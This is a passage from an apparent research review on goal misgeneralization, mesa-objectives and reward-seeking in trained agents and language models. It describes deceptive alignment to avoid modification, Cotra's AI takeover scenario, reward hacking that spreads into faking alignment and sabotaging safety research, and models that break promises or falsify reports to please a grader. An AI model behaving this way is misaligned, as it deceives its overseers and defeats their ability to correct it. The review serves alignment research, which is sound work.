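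Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. Three distances in the maze predicted whether it would go to the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. Subtracting the activation pattern associated with cheese made the network pursue cheese less, and adding a pattern for the corner made it head there more often. The researchers could make both edits at once without interference. This looks more like a collection of goals than a single search with one target, even though the network trained on only one task.

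Other edits have changed how an agent reaches its goal rather than the goal itself. Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban agent take a longer route to the same targets. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) compares ways to make a network prefer one of two routes when it was trained only to reach the end.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) came closer to replacing a goal. They trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order, on a grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The data included no rewards or labels for the agents' goals, but the grid network's activations came to represent which location the agent was heading for. The researchers then froze the networks and trained a small linear edit for each subgoal. By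 switching these edits on in the right order, they got the networks to visit the locations in new orders and in longer sequences than any in training, with high success rates.

This is good evidence that networks trained only to predict can have a goal representation that someone can set from outside. But each edit needed its own training on labelled examples, and the new tasks recombined familiar subgoals rather than introducing an entirely new kind of goal. Kobayashi and colleagues could read the subgoal well from the middle layers through to the last, but edits worked best near the middle, so the layer where a goal is easiest to read isn't always the best place to change it.

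A language model was harder to redirect by changing its activations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. They could decode the goal's approximate location from the model's activations. They then made a second version of the grid, moving the goal or the agent so that the correct step changed, and copied activations from the model's run on one version into its run on the other. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's step in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always did, but that is close to showing the model the other grid.

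The model mostly behaved like an agent pursuing the task it was given. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it always fetched the key. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistakes were steps towards the key. Keys are usually worth collecting in games, so the model may have a habit of collecting them, left over from pretraining, that competes weakly with the task.

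An edit can also produce the desired behaviour without changing what the network is aiming for. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether edits changed what a model computed from or only its output, using language models that tracked a state through a series of moves. When the researchers changed the internal representation of the current state but not the text, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers also changed the upcoming move, the answer changed accordingly, so the model was computing from the edited state.

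A common steering method produced the desired next state in 64.3 per cent of cases on one version of this task, but at most 13.4 per cent of its edit lay in the directions that carried the state. In two language tasks, the steering edits that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the model's normal change, and edits of normal size had little effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that an edit changes a model's state only if later computation uses the edited value as that state.

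A comparable test for goals would edit the agent's target and then move the obstacles. If the edit replaced the goal, the agent should find a new route to the new target, whereas an edit that only pushed it towards certain actions would send it into walls. The edits by Kobayashi and colleagues do well on this test, because the walls and coloured locations moved between tasks and the networks still reached the chosen subgoals. The single-activation edit in the maze network works in some mazes but not others, as we'd expect if it changes only one of several goals.

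## When does the learned objective come apart from the intended one?

Hubinger and colleagues explain pseudo-alignment with the example of an agent that is rewarded only for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. A network with the mesa-objective "reach a door" and one with the mesa-objective "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the first network still heads for a door, while the second heads for a red object. The second is pseudo-aligned, while the first is robustly aligned, meaning its mesa-objective continues to agree with the base objective in new situations.

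The base objective scores whole policies, while the mesa-objective scores plans in a particular situation. We can say that the two agree on a maze if the plan that the mesa-objective ranks highest also earns the highest reward.

Heading for red objects is a failure of inner alignment, but outer alignment can fail too. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to leave the maze but rewarded it for reaching any door, and one maze contains a cupboard. Going to the cupboard door earns full reward, so even a robustly aligned network may do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploiting a badly specified reward scores well on that reward, while an agent pursuing the wrong goal scores badly on the reward it was trained with.

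This test only works if we know what reward the bad behaviour would have earned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses a case where we don't. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human judgements of its answers, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If it had seen few harmful questions in training, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But the developers had told the judges to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. The judges might therefore have rewarded the same advice, in which case the reward was at fault.

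### Ways to earn full reward with the wrong objective

Hubinger and colleagues describe several kinds of pseudo-alignment, mostly using a cleaning robot as the example. In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective is something that rises with the reward in training. For example, the robot might aim to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, which cleans them as a side effect. It would scatter the dust and sweep again if it could. Another robot might clean floors only to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It would stop cleaning them if it found a better source of dust, such as a potted plant.

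Approximate alignment occurs when the network can't represent the base objective exactly. For instance, a robot with only a crude internal measure of cleanliness might leave fine dust behind.

In suboptimality alignment, an agent with the wrong objective behaves as intended because of a mistake. A robot that aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence will clean well if it believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. A better world model can make its behaviour worse, because once the robot learns that the dirt only moves elsewhere, it no longer has a reason to clean.

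Deceptive alignment is the most worrying kind. The agent has learned what the base objective is and satisfies it during training to avoid modification, while keeping a different objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid that gets reward for reaching corner A but aims to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and training can change it after each of the first two runs but not later. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

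They propose three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The agent's objective extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
2. The agent can work out that training is selecting it for some base objective, and roughly what that objective is.
3. The agent expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

A network whose only objective is to win its current game fails the first condition, because nothing after the game affects its $U$. Training on many separate short tasks doesn't obviously favour an objective that extends beyond the current task. Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is most likely if good performance requires planning across episodes.

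### Why training might settle on a proxy

A proxy can save an agent a lot of computation. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces their chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Similarly, a network that pursues a useful proxy can spend its limited computation on planning instead of working out what leads to reward.

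Proxies may also be simpler to represent, and gradient descent may reach them sooner. An agent pursuing a proxy has to predict how its actions affect that proxy. To pursue the base objective through the same proxy, it also has to know how the two are related. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that networks may become competent at pursuing proxies first and only later, if at all, become robustly aligned. This argument is informal, and it wouldn't apply if the base objective were something very easy to recognise, such as checkmate.

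### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of it in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents to play the video game CoinRun, in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

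Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, and a program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent evidently got most of its coins by happening to run into them, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

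When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the tests, and raising that share helped further. An agent that always runs right would still hit about half of the randomly placed coins by luck, so at 2 per cent, ignoring the coin would lose it the reward in only about one training level in a hundred.

Their maze agents similarly went to the upper right corner instead of the cheese. Even when the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the agents relied on location until the region was quite large. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even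 though half the keys were useless.

Shah and colleagues found similar failures in other kinds of system. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was getting. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

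In another game, the agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. By destroying the monsters, the agent had put itself in a situation it had rarely encountered in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

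Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown values. In each example, questions to the user about the unknown values came before the answer. Given "6 + 2", Gopher output "What's 6?" even though the expression had no unknown values. Gopher's parameters didn't change, so the mistake came from the task it inferred from the examples. An agent with a task-conditioned objective could make the same kind of mistake whenever its task description fits more than one goal.

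Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce failures, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't show how common such failures are in practice.

### Training on the levels that matter

Ordinary training maximises average reward, which gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose an agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese fails completely in 1 per cent of levels and does perfectly in the rest. Its average score is 0.99, so if training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can stop with this agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. They propose minimising the agent's regret in the worst case instead. Regret is how far the agent's policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return in a level $\theta$:

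$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent learns to find the cheese. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

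In experiments with three grid games, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization in two of them until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. Regret-based training usually needed fewer such levels. Its strongest version worked in all three games even when 0.001 per cent of the original levels distinguished the goals, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. When the adversary estimated that return from the best one achieved so far, one version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

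The method also needs levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and a correct reward in those levels. If no such level is available and the adversary can't create one, the method can't distinguish the goals. These requirements would make it much easier to apply to chess than to open-ended questions, where the grader often gets the important cases wrong.

### Goals left over from earlier training

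Developers often train an agent in several stages, and the goals from each stage can affect later ones. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a certain shape and colour in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 new environments, one for each possible pair.

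The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, and in 89.7 per cent of pairs held back from the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After training on the second goal, the agents were still attracted to features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than if they didn't.

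Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. This is encouraging, but all the agents had the same architecture and trained in similar mazes. These agents generally followed shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The features that an agent generalises from evidently depend on details of the set-up.

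In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a more extreme failure in small language models. They trained a model to imitate a mixture of 20 characters. Each character answered questions with three of the six labels A to F and refused the rest. The kind of question did not depend on the label. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A, D or F. The model settled on the one character that answered all three, and its accuracy rose to about 60 per cent on those labels but fell to zero on B, C and E.

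Another experiment labelled questions by year. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved the model's answers for each year in turn, but its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. These experiments show that such failures are possible, but they are not evidence about ordinary models. The researchers included no character that answered everything in the mixture, so reinforcement learning had no fully general behaviour to select. But if a model already contains several strategies that depend on context, reward on some tasks can make its behaviour worse on others.

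### Do more tasks narrow the gap?

If a network uses one $U$ for every task, each new kind of task rules out some objectives. "Go right" is no use in chess, and "sound like an encyclopedia" won't produce good forecasts. Variety also makes proxies less useful as shortcuts, because a proxy saves computation only if its relationship to the reward is fairly stable, and a mixture of unrelated tasks has few such relationships. However, Hubinger and colleagues expect complex environments to favour proxies, because such environments contain more proxies and make it harder to work out what leads to reward. Adding tasks often adds complexity, so the overall effect is uncertain.

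They also argue that ruling out every simpler objective becomes exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex. If it takes 20 bits to describe the base objective, there are about a million shorter descriptions. Their argument may be too pessimistic, because one situation can rule out many objectives at once. If each new situation eliminated half of those remaining, about 20 situations would be enough. The objectives that are difficult to rule out are those that differ from the base objective only in situations that training never includes.

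Some unintended objectives survive training because they fit something that all the training tasks have in common. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, and always booked restaurants because the user liked them. It might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, even if it knew that the user now preferred video calls. Training on thousands more bookings from before the pandemic wouldn't have corrected this. Every training task also comes with a score, so adding tasks can't rule out the objective of scoring well.

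Variety is also less effective when a network has learned different goals for different tasks. A network might aim to win material in chess and to sound authoritative when it answers questions. Adding forecasting tasks wouldn't correct either aim. To do that, the developers would need chess positions in which the best move gives up material, and questions whose correct answers sound unlikely. The number of different tasks is therefore a poor measure of how well training specifies an objective. It matters more whether the tasks include situations in which plausible wrong objectives lead to different actions from the right one, and whether the reward favours the right objective's actions.

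### What behaviour can reveal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where different goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who distinguished two kinds of ambiguity in 2016. In the first, the reward functions always lead to the same choices, as when one is double the other. In the second, they lead to different choices, but only in situations the observer hasn't yet seen. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can choose the environments can remove the second kind.

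Suppose the maze agent assigns a value of $w_d$ to doors and $w_r$ to red objects, and its discount factor is 0.99. If every door is red, the observer learns only that the sum of the two is positive. Now offer it a choice between a blue door $a$ steps away and a red ball $b$ steps away, with the episode ending at whichever it reaches first. It should choose the door if

$$0.99^{a}\,w_d > 0.99^{b}\,w_r.$$

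If the agent switches to the ball when the door is 20 steps further away, then $w_d$ is about 1.22 times $w_r$. We could not have inferred this ratio from the agent's choices in a single type of maze with only red doors, and we cannot infer the overall scale however many environments we use.

The calculation assumes that the agent plans well and that the observer knows the agent's beliefs. The robot that thinks dirt disappears would appear to value clean floors. A deceptively aligned agent would also defeat the method, because it would choose whatever it expected the observer to approve of. Shah and colleagues point out that such an agent would behave in training exactly like one that does what its designers intended.

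Training may not produce the intended objective even when the data contain enough information to identify it. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent gets its reward when the lamp comes on. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward and training does not favor either.

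### A wrong goal or a habit?

Even a complete set of behavioural tests would recover only a behavioural objective. The CoinRun agent may have only a habit of moving right and a set of reactions to obstacles, without representing the end of the level as a goal. Shah and colleagues deliberately define goal misgeneralization without requiring an internal goal, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The consistent preferences that Brown and Young found could also come from a network that simply moves towards certain shapes and colours.

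This objection seems right about most of the experiments. They show that correct rewards can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing, but not that the agent does so by planning with the wrong $U$. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) offers a stricter standard. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it represents possible outcomes and predictions about which plans lead to them, and consistently uses these representations to choose actions that it predicts will lead to outcomes it favours.

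Finding something inside the network that looks like an objective isn't enough to meet the third condition. The CoinRun agent has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the agent had been aiming for the positions the critic valued most, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it went straight through in all 114 cases. The two parts had learned different proxies, so predicting the agent's behavior from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

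Three further experiments would help to separate a planned goal from a habit:

1. Build levels in which the only way to the right-hand end starts with a long detour to the left, using obstacles that the agent has never seen. An agent planning to reach the end should take the detour, while one with a habit of moving right should get stuck.
2. Find the network's prediction of where an action leads and edit it, leaving the image on the screen unchanged. If the agent compares predicted outcomes, it should switch to whichever action now appears to lead to its goal.
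3. Train the network to predict its environment better without giving it any new reward. A planner with the wrong goal should get better at reaching it, while a habit should change much less.

Mini and colleagues' edits to a maze network provide some evidence of the second kind, because they revealed more than a fixed habit of going to the corner. But the edits changed the apparent location of a target rather than a prediction about an action, and the network could have been reacting to that location without comparing plans.

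The third experiment matters most for safety. A better world model would help a planner that failed out of ignorance, but Ngo and colleagues point out that if the planner's goal is wrong, it can make the problem worse, because the planner then pursues that goal more competently.

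## Does varied training teach an agent to pursue its score?

Training an agent on more tasks can't rule out that its objective is to score well, and might even make that objective more likely. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that training on diverse tasks pushes a capable model towards whatever scores well. Alex Turner argued the same year that the usual reason for expecting agents to want reward is a bad one. Researchers have since studied the question in models from a real training run.

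### Cotra's argument

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains one large network, Alex, to write software and novels, play games, make forecasts and do many other things. Human judgements and automatic measures of performance determine its rewards. She assumes that this kind of training is enough to produce an AI that could transform science. She also assumes that Magma doesn't stop before its models could overpower humanity, and that it takes only basic precautions against that danger. She doesn't necessarily believe these last two assumptions, but makes them to find out what would happen without special efforts. The argument has five steps:

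1. Training makes Alex good at its tasks, and well-behaved as far as human evaluators can tell.
2. Alex develops an understanding of the world that it can apply to new problems, and it can make creative plans for long-term goals.
3. Alex also understands its own situation. It knows that it is a machine-learning model, how Magma trains it and how the people who judge it think. Cotra calls this situational awareness.
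4. Human judges make systematic errors, so a misleading answer sometimes earns more than an honest one. Alex can work out when this is so, and training pushes it to act on what it knows. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
5. Once Magma deploys many copies of Alex, they change the world faster than people can follow. Taking control then becomes a better way to achieve most goals than continuing to please people.

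The first two steps are premises, and Cotra argues that the others probably follow by default. She concludes that, under her assumptions, an AI takeover is more likely than not. She expects Alex would probably become more patient if Magma caught an early attempt and punished it with a large negative reward.

The fourth step bears on Alex's objective. Suppose one judge marks down summaries that admit uncertainty, and another gives extra marks for long proofs. A network of separate rules would have to learn each bias from that judge's rewards. A planner that can predict its judges can exploit both biases with one method, and can use the same method on a new judge.

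Cotra's claim here is about how Alex behaves, and she leaves open what it values. A score-seeker would play the training game, but so would a fixed-goal agent that wanted to avoid modification. In her final step, both have a reason to take control, because the score-seeker could keep its rewards high forever and the fixed-goal agent would gain the freedom and resources to pursue its own goal.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on reward itself overlooks similar motives that are at least about as plausible. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, and agents with these other motives pose different risks. So even if Cotra is right about the behaviour, we still don't know the mesa-objective.

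### Reward as a cause of learning

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns what reward does mechanically. In a simple policy-gradient method, the network takes an action $a$ after receiving an observation $o$ and a task description $c$. Training then changes its parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, c),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $A$ measures how much better the action scored than usual. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. $A$ determines how far training moves the parameters in that direction, or in the opposite one if the action scored badly. The network never receives $A$ as an input. Reward strengthens the computation that produced the action, whatever that computation was about.

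Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes Turner's example of an AI with a rule that runs a particular grabbing routine when its trash detector is active near the centre of its view. If the AI gets a reward for collecting trash, training strengthens the rule. The rule involves trash and a movement, but not reward. An AI with a few hundred such rules could earn nearly all the available reward without a concept of reward.

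Having the concept of a score is also not enough to make an agent pursue it. The brain very likely uses some form of reinforcement learning, and neuroscientists know that stimulating certain parts of it is highly rewarding, yet they don't generally wire their own brains for stimulation.

Turner seems right that "training selects for reward, so the agent will want reward" is a bad inference. It confuses the base objective with the mesa-objective. But his argument doesn't show that agents won't pursue reward. If training strengthens whatever computation came before a high reward, it will also strengthen reasoning about how to get a high reward whenever that reasoning came before one.

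### When a model understands its grader

A trash robot has no concept of being trained, but a language model has learned a great deal about machine learning before it receives its first reward. It can therefore reason about what a grader would probably check. If it does so in a few responses and they score better than the rest, training by the formula above makes that kind of reasoning more common. On this reply, Turner's account of reward is correct and explains how Cotra's conclusion comes about.

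The reply depends on the model occasionally thinking about its grader without any push from training, because training can't reinforce something that never happens. Neuroscientists who never try brain stimulation never get the reward that would reinforce it. But a model that writes millions of graded responses has far more opportunities to try reasoning about its grader, and it loses little by trying.

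Reasoning about the grader must also earn a higher score than the model would have got without it. If the model already does its tasks well and the grader is accurate, this reasoning adds nothing, so training doesn't favour it. It helps only when the grading is faulty or the task description leaves out something the grader checks. For example, a coding task might ask only for a faster function while hidden tests also require a certain output format. A model that guessed the format would score better without doing anything its designers would object to, but it would also be getting into the habit of considering what the grader is likely to check.

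*Physics of RL*, an informal essay with a mathematical toy model, accepts that even infinitely long training might never produce reward-seeking, because a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation. Whether reward-seeking develops depends on how often the model reasons about reward at the start of training, how much this helps, and how quickly the alternatives improve. The number of environments can affect the last two.

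### Why variety could favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how such pressures make some traits of a model more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested the framework on real models and training pipelines. Earlier arguments about these pressures, including Cotra's and Turner's, were mostly made in words. The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from *Physics of RL*.

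A simpler calculation, which keeps the total amount of training fixed, gives the basic reason. Suppose that each response uses either a general strategy, with probability $p$, or a local rule that is useful in only one environment. The general strategy earns $g$ on average and the local rule earns $\ell$, so the expected reward is $pg + (1-p)\ell$. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the general strategy, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Then

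$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = p(1-p)(g-\ell).$$

Gradient ascent on $z$ makes the general strategy more common only while it earns more than the local rule. The gradient is also very small while the strategy is rare. With an advantage of 0.2, the gradient is 250 times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.001$.

Variety comes in because $g$ and $\ell$ both rise with practice. Say that each strategy gets $S$ training updates in all, spread evenly over $N$ environments. A local rule benefits only from the updates in its own environment. For the general strategy, an update in any other environment is worth a fraction $t$ of an update in this one. The useful practice per environment is then

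$$n_{\text{local}} = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad n_{\text{general}} = \frac{S}{N}\,\big[1 + t(N-1)\big].$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $S = 10{,}000$, $t = 0.5$, and a reward of $1 - e^{-n/1000}$ after $n$ useful updates.

| Environments | Practice, local rule | Practice, general strategy | Reward, local rule | Reward, general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
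| 10 | 1,000 | 5,500 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,005 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As a fixed budget of training updates is spread over more environments, the practice each local rule gets shrinks toward zero, while the general strategy always keeps at least half of what it had. This is the budget model of Hubinger and colleagues with training updates in place of bits of optimization. Both versions share a weakness, because real tasks overlap and local rules transfer too. If an update to a local rule helps a tenth as much in other environments, the general strategy's advantage in practice at 100 environments shrinks from about 50-fold to less than fivefold.

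A rare strategy also gets less practice. If the general strategy appears in only one response in a thousand, then with $t = 0.5$ training initially strengthens it faster than the local rules only when there are more than about 2,000 environments. If it appears in one response in a hundred, about 200 are enough. *Physics of RL* describes a similar relationship, but assumes that training continues until it converges rather than fixing the amount of computation. In its simulations, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win rises as its initial frequency falls, following a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. The essay assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill at the tasks.

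This calculation applies to any strategy that works across many environments, not only to reward-seeking. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well across environments. So does a task-follower's method of reading the instructions carefully and trying to do what they ask. Variety is a reason to expect general strategies rather than local ones, but a task-conditioned objective is as general as the objective of scoring well.

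Training can favour reward-seeking over following the task, or the reverse, only in cases where the two earn different rewards. With 2 per cent of the answer keys wrong, as in the earlier example, reward-seeking earns at most 0.02 more than following the task. At $p = 0.001$ the resulting push towards reward-seeking is about 0.00002, which the noise of training can easily hide. The push is 210 times stronger if the model already reasons about its grader in 30 per cent of responses. Small faults in grading therefore matter most in a model that already reasons about its grader.

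The commenter who mentioned arithmetic also wanted the model to include a penalty for using a strategy. Knowing that the grader rewards checkmate doesn't help a network find it, so a reward-seeker still needs all the skills of a chess player. If reward-seeking only directs skills the network needs anyway, training might get better results by improving those skills without adding reward-seeking. The objection is strongest where the task description already specifies what the grader checks, as in chess, and weakest where the network has to guess.

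### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can cheat without thinking about reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, or getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, or reasoning about what would get a high reward and acting on it. The boat in a well-known racing game that went round in circles collecting points was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to hard-code the answers to some tests because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

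Researchers therefore can't measure reward-seeking by counting how often a model cheats. Asking the model to choose between its grader and its user doesn't work well either, because capable models may recognise the question as a test. In one such test, a model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed the model's beliefs instead. They generated thousands of fictional news articles, academic papers, company memos and other documents in which a grader rewards one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model to predict these documents and a second copy to predict documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described an AI acting on the preferences, so the model had no such behavior to imitate.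 The researchers could then have both copies write code without mentioning anyone's preferences in the prompt.

The measure is how much more often the model uses a feature $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants it and the other authority $D$ doesn't:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The documents need to describe an opposing authority because, in early trials that described only one, the models often assumed that the other authorities would agree with it. A model that wrote single quotes because "the grader likes them" might have been trying to please users, assuming that they liked single quotes too.

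The researchers tested four checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from a capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions, and ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

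In every pairing that included the grader, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. In pairings without the grader, the average gap changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown as well. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on two of the other three main sets of tasks.

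The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job. Some copies of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

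| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A second task, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern. Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. It may have already held this belief, until the documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed it.

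### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which of the three each copy had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had favoured the grader, and training moved the copy towards users, but not quite far enough to cancel that preference. The sign of a single gap is therefore a poor guide to what a model is pursuing. Changes in the gap during training are more informative, because any bias in the documents is the same for every checkpoint.

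Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent test. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. On one feature, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the version based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the version based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the gpt-oss-120b version had become more strongly reward-seeking. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of doing that wouldn't explain why these models became more sensitive to a grader's taste in code.

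All the evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from one run of one model. The tasks were mostly short, and the models didn't always recall the documents when needed. The run also doesn't test the prediction about diversity, because later checkpoints had received more reinforcement learning and the researchers didn't compare them with a run that used the same computation on fewer environments.

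In one attempt at replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and didn't find the effect. The most obvious explanation is that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, but the test may also have been badly tuned. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents and training procedure to work, and warn that with a new model it would be hard to tell which was the case. Either way, reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking.

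### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* examined what else a model learns when cheating is rewarded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments, where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research.

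Pursuing a high score doesn't obviously explain this, because sabotaging a research project doesn't raise the score on a coding test. The model seems to have learned something broader from being rewarded for acts it understood to be illicit, perhaps that it was the kind of system that works against its developers.

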